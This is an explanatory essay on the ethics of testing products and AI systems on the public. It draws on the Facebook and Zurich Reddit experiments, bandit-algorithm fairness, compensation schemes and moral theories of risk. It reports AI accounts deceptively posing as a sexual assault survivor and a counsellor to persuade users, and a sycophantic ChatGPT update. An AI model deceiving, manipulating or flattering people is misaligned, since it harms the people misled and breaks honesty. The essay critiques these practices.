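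Robotaxis do better on approval. In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides at all hours across San Francisco. An elected governor appoints the commissioners, so their approval has some democratic authority, but they accepted the risk on the city's behalf over the objections of city officials. That October, another state agency suspended Cruise's driverless permit after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. Public officials therefore gave residents some protection, but residents still had no practical way to withdraw.

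The closest match is a declared test under the EU's AI Act, which requires consent, approval by an authority and a right to leave, but doesn't require that participants have a say in the design. None of the public AI releases in these cases meets all four conditions.

### Facebook's emotion experiment

In January 2012 Facebook altered the News Feed, its stream of friends' posts, for 689,003 people without telling them. For one week, software showed one group fewer posts containing positive words and another group fewer posts containing negative words. For comparison groups, it hid posts at random.

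*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports that people who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words in their own posts, by about one word in a thousand, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect.

According to The New York Times' *Facebook Tinkers With Users' Emotions in News Feed Experiment* (2014), Adam Kramer, who worked at Facebook, later said the researchers wanted to investigate the common worry that friends' cheerful posts make people feel left out. The results suggested the opposite. The effects were tiny, and anyone could still find the hidden posts on friends' own pages. But the researchers could not have been sure of the results in advance, and nobody in the experiment had a chance to refuse.

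The Facebook emotional contagion paper treated users' acceptance of the site's data policy as informed consent. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* describes an enormous outcry over this and the lack of meaningful outside review. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining consent and letting participants opt out, but he defended the decision to publish.

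### Zurich's persuasion experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran their covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to challenge it and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, AI-run accounts replied to 1,061 posts, according to the researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). The Decoder reports 1,783 comments in total.

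The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. After they excluded posts that had since disappeared, 478 remained.

| Source of reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI that also knew the author's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% |
| AI that knew only the post | 17% |
| AI trained on replies that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human users of the forum | 3% |

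To personalise replies, another model inferred those traits from the author's last 100 posts and comments. This inference was one of the most intrusive parts of the study, yet it made no clear difference to persuasion. The comparison with human users is less reliable than the comparison among the AI replies, because nobody assigned posts to human users at random.

A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful or unethical content before it was posted. The AI accounts still claimed to be a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The instructions to the models falsely stated that the forum's users had given informed consent, iAfrica reports.

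The moderators learned of the study only after it ended. They told the forum's users in April 2025 and complained to the university. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish their results, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the principal investigator received a warning but the university stood by its approval of the study.

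The researchers argued that their work could help online communities protect users from more malicious uses of AI, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. They had also objected that earlier studies relied on paid participants who knew they were being watched. This applies the argument for learning by deployment to persuasion. It has some force, since forum users who knew which replies came from AI would have treated them differently.

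But researchers can get consent without revealing everything. The researchers could have recruited forum members who agreed that some replies over the next few months might come from AI, without saying which ones. Those volunteers might have been more suspicious than ordinary users, which would have made the results less realistic, but everyone who discussed a painful subject with an invented survivor would have known that this could happen.

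### Why research rules rarely bind companies

The Common Rule, one of the codes behind van de Poel's framework, covers research that the US federal government conducts or funds, though universities and journals often apply it more widely. As a private company running its own study, Facebook had no duty to follow the rule. Cornell University, where two of the paper's authors worked or studied, decided that its review rules did not apply either, because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The Common Rule did not bar the authors from using the data.

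*Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability to encourage COVID-19 vaccination across countries* tested advertisements through Meta's platform under a similar division of labour. A university ethics board let the study proceed without consent because Meta handled all contact with individuals and gave the researchers only totals. That may be reasonable for mild messages about vaccines, but it also means a platform's ordinary practice can become the standard for university research. According to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication Research and Practice*, platforms do not ask users to consent to such tests and rarely tell them the tests are happening.

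The rules may be weak even within a university. Zurich's ethics committee warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but the university said the committee's decisions were not legally binding. Still, the researchers had to submit a plan and later faced a complaint procedure. A company testing the same bots as a commercial product might have broken the forum's rules or consumer law, but it would not usually have needed review by an ethics committee.

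### The case for controlled tests

Some researchers think people direct their anger at the wrong practice. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one, participants read about a hospital director who wanted to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. The director either put the reminder on every doctor's badge, put it on posters in every treatment room, or randomly assigned patients to one or the other to see which worked better. On a 1-to-5 scale of appropriateness, participants rated the badges 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

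The researchers also analysed participants' reasons in four of the studies. Of those who read about an experiment, 18% complained that patients had not consented or been told about it. Fewer than 1% of those who read about the director or doctor imposing one option on everyone made that complaint, although those patients had not consented either. Healthcare workers reacted much as laypeople did.

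If a company may give all its users either of two versions, it seems it may also give each version to half of them to find out which is better. Meyer (2019) argued in a lecture that organisations with captive audiences often have an ethical obligation to experiment. A controlled test on a few users also exposes fewer people than an untested launch. In April 2025 OpenAI tested the flattering model on a small number of users before giving it to everyone, and the launch is much harder to defend than the test.

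Other researchers dispute how many people dislike experiments themselves. In Meyer's scenario about self-driving cars, 11.5% objected to one design policy, 19.0% to the other and 28.0% to an experiment comparing them. If different people disliked each policy, 30.5% would object to at least one of them, so dislike of the policies could account for all the objections to the experiment. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn re-analysed seven of the nine scenarios, including this one, in *Experimentation Aversion* (2019). They estimated that people rated the experiments (3.48) about as highly as the policy they liked less (3.44). They also argued that the hospital scenario made the director look negligent for withholding a useful reminder.

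Vogt, Heck and colleagues (2024), in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, answered the statistical objection by asking each person to rate both options and the experiment. Among 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 laypeople, between 28% and 57%, depending on the scenario, rated the experiment lower than the option they liked less. Aversion was weakest for trials of COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, perhaps because people did not assume that experts already knew the answer.

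A third team ran seven studies and found aversion only when it repeated one of Meyer's studies exactly, according to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the team had changed many details at once and that some of its measures did show aversion. Many people seem to dislike some experiments more than the options being compared, but this depends heavily on the wording and topic.

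The ethical argument does not depend on how common this reaction is, but it does require that both options be acceptable if imposed on everyone. Few people would accept a Facebook that hid happy posts from all its users to see whether they became sadder, or a forum full of bots with invented traumas, and random assignment cannot make such treatment acceptable. The argument also does not show that consent is unnecessary. Meyer and colleagues agree that people can often reasonably insist on consent before anyone imposes an untested policy, but argue that this demand should apply to launches as well as tests.

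### Children and people in distress

Informed consent assumes an adult who can weigh a risk. Research on children normally requires a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's agreement. Research rules also usually let parents accept only a small risk unless the child may benefit, so even an informed parent could not volunteer a child for a seriously risky experiment that would help only later users. Chatbot accounts offer much less protection, since a teenager can tick a box without a parent knowing. Facebook's experiment could include anyone who viewed the site in English, and Facebook accepts users from the age of 13.

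An adult may agree to a chatbot's terms while well and then turn to it during a crisis, when its advice is hardest to judge. Someone emotionally dependent on the chatbot may also find it hard to stop using it. By OpenAI's estimates, any release to all of ChatGPT's users will reach many people who show signs of suicidal planning. Their protection cannot depend on their own caution, so a developer could, for example, keep a new version out of conversations that show acute distress until it has tested the version for such conversations.

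Van de Poel wants extra protection for vulnerable people, but as Mollen points out, researchers who don't know who is in their experiment cannot easily exclude or protect the vulnerable. The Zurich researchers could not know whether a person arguing with their invented assault survivor was a real survivor. A chatbot company can estimate a user's age or state of mind from conversations, but only by examining very private material.

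Leaving vulnerable people out of every test would not protect them either, because they would then use the finished product without evidence of how it affects people like them. Drug makers usually test a drug in adults first and then run smaller, closely supervised studies in children. A chatbot developer could do the same, with parents' permission and clinicians on call. It should finish those studies before releasing the new version to minors, because pediatric drug studies often fall behind schedule once the drug is on sale.

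## Who bears the risk and who gains

People can freely agree to a test and still get a bad deal from it. Someone has to decide whom to ask first, and whether the people who benefit from the results owe anything to those the test harmed. Computer scientists study part of this problem mathematically because websites and apps constantly experiment on their users.

### Exploration as a cost on current users

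Suppose a navigation app must send each driver over one of two bridges, and there isn't yet enough data to tell which is faster. If the app always picks the bridge with the better record so far, one early traffic jam could make the faster bridge look slow, and the app might never use it again, leaving the error uncorrected. To avoid this, the app occasionally sends a driver over the bridge that looks slower. This is called exploration, and that driver risks a slower trip so that later drivers arrive sooner.

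Computer scientists measure this loss as *regret*, the difference between what people got and what they would have got from the best option for them. If the slower bridge adds 5 minutes and 40 drivers take it, the total regret is 200 minutes. An app that never explores can still cause regret if it misjudges which option is best.

Bird, Barocas and colleagues, in *Exploring or Exploiting*, drew attention to the ethics of AI systems that run such experiments automatically, including in transport and health. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, then expressed the worry about unfairness mathematically. An *externality* is a side effect that one party imposes on another. The paper treats exploration as one that later users impose on the current user, because the app would have no reason to pick the worse-looking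 bridge if nobody came afterwards. The expected first-period loss in Gans's model is an externality of this kind.

They also ask whether one group can lose because another group uses the same system. In their example, a majority of 95% of drivers can reach only the top bridge. Of the other 5%, one in twenty can reach both bridges and the rest can reach only the bottom one. Only 0.25% of all drivers have a choice, so only they can end up on the wrong bridge. The app uses a common method that scores each bridge by its average result so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus shrinks as more drivers cross, so the method favours whichever bridge the app has less data on.

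If only the minority use the app, most of its data come from the bottom bridge, so it sends drivers who have a choice over the top one. Once the majority join, it has far more data on the top bridge and sends those drivers over the bottom one. This change hurts the minority if the top bridge is better and helps them if the bottom one is. When the top bridge is better, the minority's expected regret grows with the square root of the number of users, whereas without the majority it would have stayed below a fixed ceiling however many people used the app.

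With a million users, the example sets the difference between the bridges at 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. If all 2,500 drivers with a choice take the worse bridge, they lose 2.5 in total. With 100 million users, the difference is 0.0001 and 250,000 drivers have a choice, so they can lose at most 25. A hundred times as many users therefore raises the maximum loss tenfold. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this growth in loss both when the top bridge is better and when the bottom one is. The bridges are so similar that even all the data cannot reliably show which is better, so an algorithm that does well in one case must do badly in the other.

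The loss per driver is tiny. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, consider the example somewhat pathological because the difference between the bridges shrinks as the number of users grows. If the difference stays fixed, the app eventually identifies the better bridge, and in the long run the majority can only help the minority. They accept that the minority can still lose early on, and current users are by definition early users.

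### When nobody needs to explore

Exploration is sometimes unnecessary. A *greedy* algorithm gives each person whatever looks best for them on the evidence so far, so no current user has to accept a worse-looking option. Raghavan and colleagues prove that if users are varied enough, a greedy algorithm learns almost as fast as any other method. Under some further assumptions, its regret grows no faster than roughly the cube root of the number of users. For a million users, the cube root is 100 and the square root is 1,000. The harm a majority can do to a minority also almost disappears.

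Because patients differ in age, weight and genes, doctors who prescribe what seems best for each one will still try a range of doses, and each result helps them predict the next.

The proof depends on strong assumptions, however. The same formula must link each option's features to its results for everyone. Those features must also vary at random in every respect, and the guarantee weakens as the variation shrinks. The system must also observe how each person fared, in large enough batches of data.

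OpenAI's update of April 2025 did not meet these conditions. The company gave everyone the same new version, so after the launch it could not compare versions across users, and users' ratings were a poor measure of how people fared. A developer that can match versions to individual users and measure how they fare might come closer to meeting the conditions, but the model does not include third parties.

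### The cheapest people to test on

When a system does have to explore, the method with the lowest total loss can be very unfair. Baek and Farias give an example in which two groups share an option that is in fact bad, and each group also has a better option of its own. If the shared option is worth 0, group A's own option is worth 0.5 and group B's is worth 0.7, then each test of the shared option means a loss of 0.5 for someone in group A or 0.7 for someone in group B. The total loss is lowest when group A does all the testing.

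Group A gains nothing from group B's presence, because it would have needed just as many tests alone, while group B learns the answer without testing. Baek and Farias prove that this happens generally when each group chooses from a fixed list of separate options. In the long run, any method with the lowest total regret leaves the group whose best option is the worst among the groups no better off than if it had learned alone.

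Their remedy comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. They calculate how much each group gains compared with learning alone, then choose the division of testing that maximizes the product of those gains. The product is zero if any group gains nothing, so this method ensures that every group gains whenever all of them can. Nash showed that it is the only solution that leaves no way to make one party better off without making another worse off, treats identical parties identically, does not depend on the units in which each party measures its gains, and stays the same if an option that was not chosen is removed.

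Their formulas give the following regret for groups A and B. Regret in this model grows with the logarithm of the number of users, so each figure is a multiple of that logarithm.

| How the groups learn | Cost to A | Cost to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 4.0 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| Together, at the lowest total cost | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Together, under the bargaining solution | 3.0 | 1.4 | 4.4 |

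Group B now does about a quarter of the tests, and the total cost rises by 10%.

Baek and Farias also applied the method to records of 5,700 patients on warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can differ tenfold between patients. They calculated what three racial groups would gain if doctors learned the right doses from all of them together. When the total gain was largest, one group gained 69.2 and another 7.6. The bargaining solution changed these gains to 49.4 and 24.6 and reduced the total by only 0.8%. When they divided patients by age instead, it reduced the total by about 6%.

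Fairness sometimes requires giving up a large share of the total gain. In simulations where one group shared options with all the others, the bargaining solution typically reduced the total gain by a third with three groups and by half with fifty.

A company that measures its losses in revenue has a similar incentive to test on the customers who pay least. This policy could look efficient in any report that gives only totals.

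### Repaying the first group

One group can also do all the testing if the others compensate it. Suppose ten groups of 1,000 people use a system one after another. Each person in the first group loses 2 units, and what is learned from them lets each person in the nine later groups gain 1 unit. The first group loses 2,000 units, and the later groups gain 9,000 in total.

| Arrangement | Each of the first 1,000 | Each of the 9,000 later users | Total |
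|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | −2 | +1 | +7,000 |
| A levy of about 0.22 on each later user | 0 | +0.78 | +7,000 |
| A levy of 0.30 on each later user | +0.70 | +0.70 | +7,000 |

The smaller levy repays the first group in full, and the larger one gives everybody an equal share of the gain. Later users still come out well ahead. Someone who defends the release by its total of +7,000 therefore cannot also claim that repayment is unaffordable, unless collecting and distributing the money would cost a great deal. The first group still bears its loss unless later users actually pay.

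A smaller test makes repayment even easier. If testing 100 people provided as much information as testing 1,000, the loss would fall to 200 units and the levy to about 0.02.

### When the loss is a death

A levy works well for lost money or time. But the first group's loss of 2,000 units might instead be one death, with the other 999 people unharmed. The average loss is still 2 units, but nobody can repay the person who died. Later users could pay all 1,000 people in advance for taking the risk, much as some employers pay more for dangerous work, and could support the dead person's family afterwards.

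The gains can differ in the same way. The 9,000 units might be a small convenience for each of 9,000 people or, if a death counts as 2,000 units, between four and five lives saved. The total is +7,000 in both cases, and moral theories disagree about whether the difference matters.

Utilitarians ultimately care only about total welfare, so they can accept one death if others benefit enough. In *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics*, the bioethicist Nir Eyal points out that delays also cause deaths, although nobody holds an ethics committee responsible when patients die waiting for a treatment. He thinks a study that might cure HIV could be ethical even if its participants could expect more risk than benefit.

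Utilitarianism supports much stricter rules for research than its reputation suggests. Abusing participants destroys trust in medicine, which costs lives later, and people usually judge their own interests best, which is a reason to let them refuse. Adding up the expected harm to everyone also favours small tests. A trial that exposes 100 people to a one-in-1,000 risk of serious injury would cause 0.1 injuries on average, while a release that exposes a million people to a one-in-10,000 risk would cause 100. A utilitarian would choose the trial if it taught as much as the release, even though each participant faced ten times the risk.

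In "Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects" (1969), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that medical progress is an optional goal. He thought we owe later generations an unplundered planet but not new cures, so we do not wrong them if we conquer a disease more slowly. He accepted that society may ask more of people when a calamity such as an epidemic threatens it.

Jonas also proposed that researchers first recruit people who understand and share the experiment's purpose, above all scientists themselves. They should turn last to poor, uninformed or captive people, who are the easiest to recruit. He thought sick people should take part only in experiments on their own disease.

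OpenAI's internal trial of its long-running model fits this order because the company's own staff took the first risks, but the flattering update does not. Jonas's view also gives little support to defending early release as a way to improve products sooner. Someone who argues that early release will prevent a catastrophe has a better case under his exception, but would have to show that the catastrophe is a real danger and that the release makes it less likely.

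The weakness of his order is that the best-informed volunteers, such as OpenAI's staff, may not resemble the people whom a product harms.

Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon (*What We Owe to Each Other*, 1998) hold that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject the principles permitting it. They compare people's objections one at a time, so 9,000 small conveniences cannot together outweigh a death. But they disagree about whether to judge a person's objection by the risk the person faced beforehand or by what actually happened to them.

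In "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), Johann Frick defends judging a policy by what each person can expect beforehand. In the levy example, each person in the first group can expect to lose 2 units so that each later user can gain 1, so the first group has the stronger objection. Payment in advance would answer that objection, as would a lottery. If the first 1,000 were drawn at random from all 10,000 people, each person would have a 10% chance of losing 2 and a 90% chance of gaining 1, for an expected gain of 0.7. Everyone would then have a reason to accept, even if the loss were one death. But a lottery requires everyone to be available at the start, when many of a product's later users may still be children.

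If we judge by what actually happens to each person, neither the payment nor the lottery answers the objection of the person who dies. Later users have no objection of comparable weight to a delay if all they would lose is convenience. But if some of them would have died because of the delay, the objections on both sides are equally serious, and Scanlon allows the number of people on each side to break the tie.

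Both versions have awkward consequences. Judging by what actually happens to people seems to forbid ordinary activities that make life more convenient for many but will eventually kill someone, such as delivering parcels by road. Judging beforehand can make a release acceptable only because nobody knows who will die. If a blood test could identify those people in advance, the same release would become unacceptable, even though the number of deaths would be the same.

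*Utilitarianism and Research Ethics* adds that many modern followers of Kant worry more about a large risk to a few known people than about small risks spread over many. This view protects a patient in a dangerous trial better than it protects pedestrians, who each face a small risk and can't be identified in advance.

### What current users owe to others

Current users have gained from people who took risks before them. Patients who take HIV drugs today benefit from what doctors learned when others took ddI and ddC. The bioethicist John Harris concludes that everyone has a duty to take part in medical research. According to *Privacy revisited*, he argues that people who have benefited from earlier research owe the same to future generations, and that those who refuse are freeloading. He adds that if nobody took part, preventable diseases would persist and harm people.

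*Free Riders and Pious Sons* argues more narrowly that people who willingly accept the benefits of an institution such as scientific research have a reason, in fairness, to support it, and to participate where that is necessary and the burden is reasonable. Brassington replies that most people already pay for medical progress through taxes or insurance, so they are not free riding.

That reply is stronger for commercial products than for research that depends on volunteers. Someone who subscribes to a chatbot has paid the company's price, and buying a product does not normally create a duty to help the seller with testing. Research that depends on volunteers cannot produce results if everyone refuses to take part, however much funding it has.

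Even if the duty exists, it gives people a reason to volunteer but does not entitle a company to enrol them without asking. The duty also depends on the lessons reaching other people. According to *Solidarity and the ethics of exposing others to risk in medical research*, participants should share the resulting knowledge without demanding compensation, but the results must be a public good available to whoever needs it, including people who cannot afford it. A company that keeps the results to itself cannot ask its users for this kind of solidarity and should expect to pay them for the information.

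### Who gained in the main cases

The reciprocity argument is most convincing when current users live to become later users. In the levy example, people in the first group recover their loss after using the improved system for two more rounds, and they are ahead after a third. Many people who used ChatGPT in April 2025 probably still use it and benefit from the tests for sycophancy that OpenAI added, but someone whom that month's update seriously harmed may not. Melanoma patients who took nivolumab early did not have to wait to benefit, because the drug itself prolonged their lives.

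In other cases, the people who bore the risk were not the ones who gained. Most patients who took Zepzelca for relapsed lung cancer were too ill to benefit from the discovery, years later, that it was no better than older chemotherapy. Elaine Herzberg, who was killed by Uber's test car, could not benefit from what engineers learned afterwards. Any defence of exposing her or the patients to these risks has to rest on the benefits to other people.

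Companies sometimes keep what they learn private, as Cruise did at first when it left out of its reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian. If five companies build similar systems and none shares its findings, five groups of 1,000 may each lose 2,000 units discovering the same fault, or 10,000 in total. If the first company publishes what it found, the other four groups can avoid the loss. OpenAI's public account of the April update let other developers test for the same problem without exposing anyone to it. Aduhelm's abandoned trial was worse than a withheld result because it produced no answer to publish.

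### Comparing the remedies

A *compensation fund* comes closest to the levy in the example. The United States set one up for vaccines in the 1980s. A tax on each dose pays people injured by vaccines, who do not have to prove that anyone was at fault. A fund can pay quickly and cover third parties. But if every company pays the same levy however much harm it causes, the levy gives them no financial reason to be careful.

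*Liability*, which Gans favours, provides that reason. It works best when the cause is obvious, as when a car hits someone. But suppose a new chatbot version raises the number of users who suffer some serious harm from 15 to 18 in every 10,000. The new version caused three of the 18 cases, but nobody can tell which three. Each victim can show only a one-in-six chance that it was to blame, while civil courts usually require a cause to be more likely than not, so all 18 could lose in court. A fund could pay each victim a sixth of their loss and charge the company for three cases, so that it still had a reason to prevent them.

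*Free access to the improved version* costs a company little, but it helps only people who survive, still need the product and would otherwise have had to pay for it. It would be worth nothing to the many people who already use ChatGPT for free, and free rides would be of little use to a pedestrian injured by a robotaxi.

Publishing the findings increases the benefit from a loss that has already happened and prevents other companies from repeating it, but it does not compensate anyone for that loss. A company can describe a fault without revealing the design of its whole system, so commercial secrecy is a weak excuse for withholding the findings.

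*Starting with the people who stand to gain most* can remove the need to compensate them, because the first users may benefit overall even if the product later disappoints everyone else. The ddI programme did this by offering the drug to patients for whom AZT had failed. This policy differs from testing on people who have the least to lose, though the two are easy to confuse because both select people with poor alternatives. The ddI patients had a real chance of benefit, whereas group A in Baek and Farias's example tested an option worse than the one it already had.

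Researchers can reduce the loss further while a test is running. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (Chien, Deliu and colleagues, 2022) describes *adaptive* trials, which assign more patients to the treatment that is doing better as results come in, or drop one that is doing badly. Fewer participants then get the worse treatment, but the results are harder to analyse and few trials use the method.

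The choice of first users also affects who can benefit later, because lessons from a test may not apply to people unlike those who took part. Chien and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, whom researchers have usually left out of vaccine trials to protect them and their babies. As a result, pregnant women and their babies have often gone without protection against dangerous infections.
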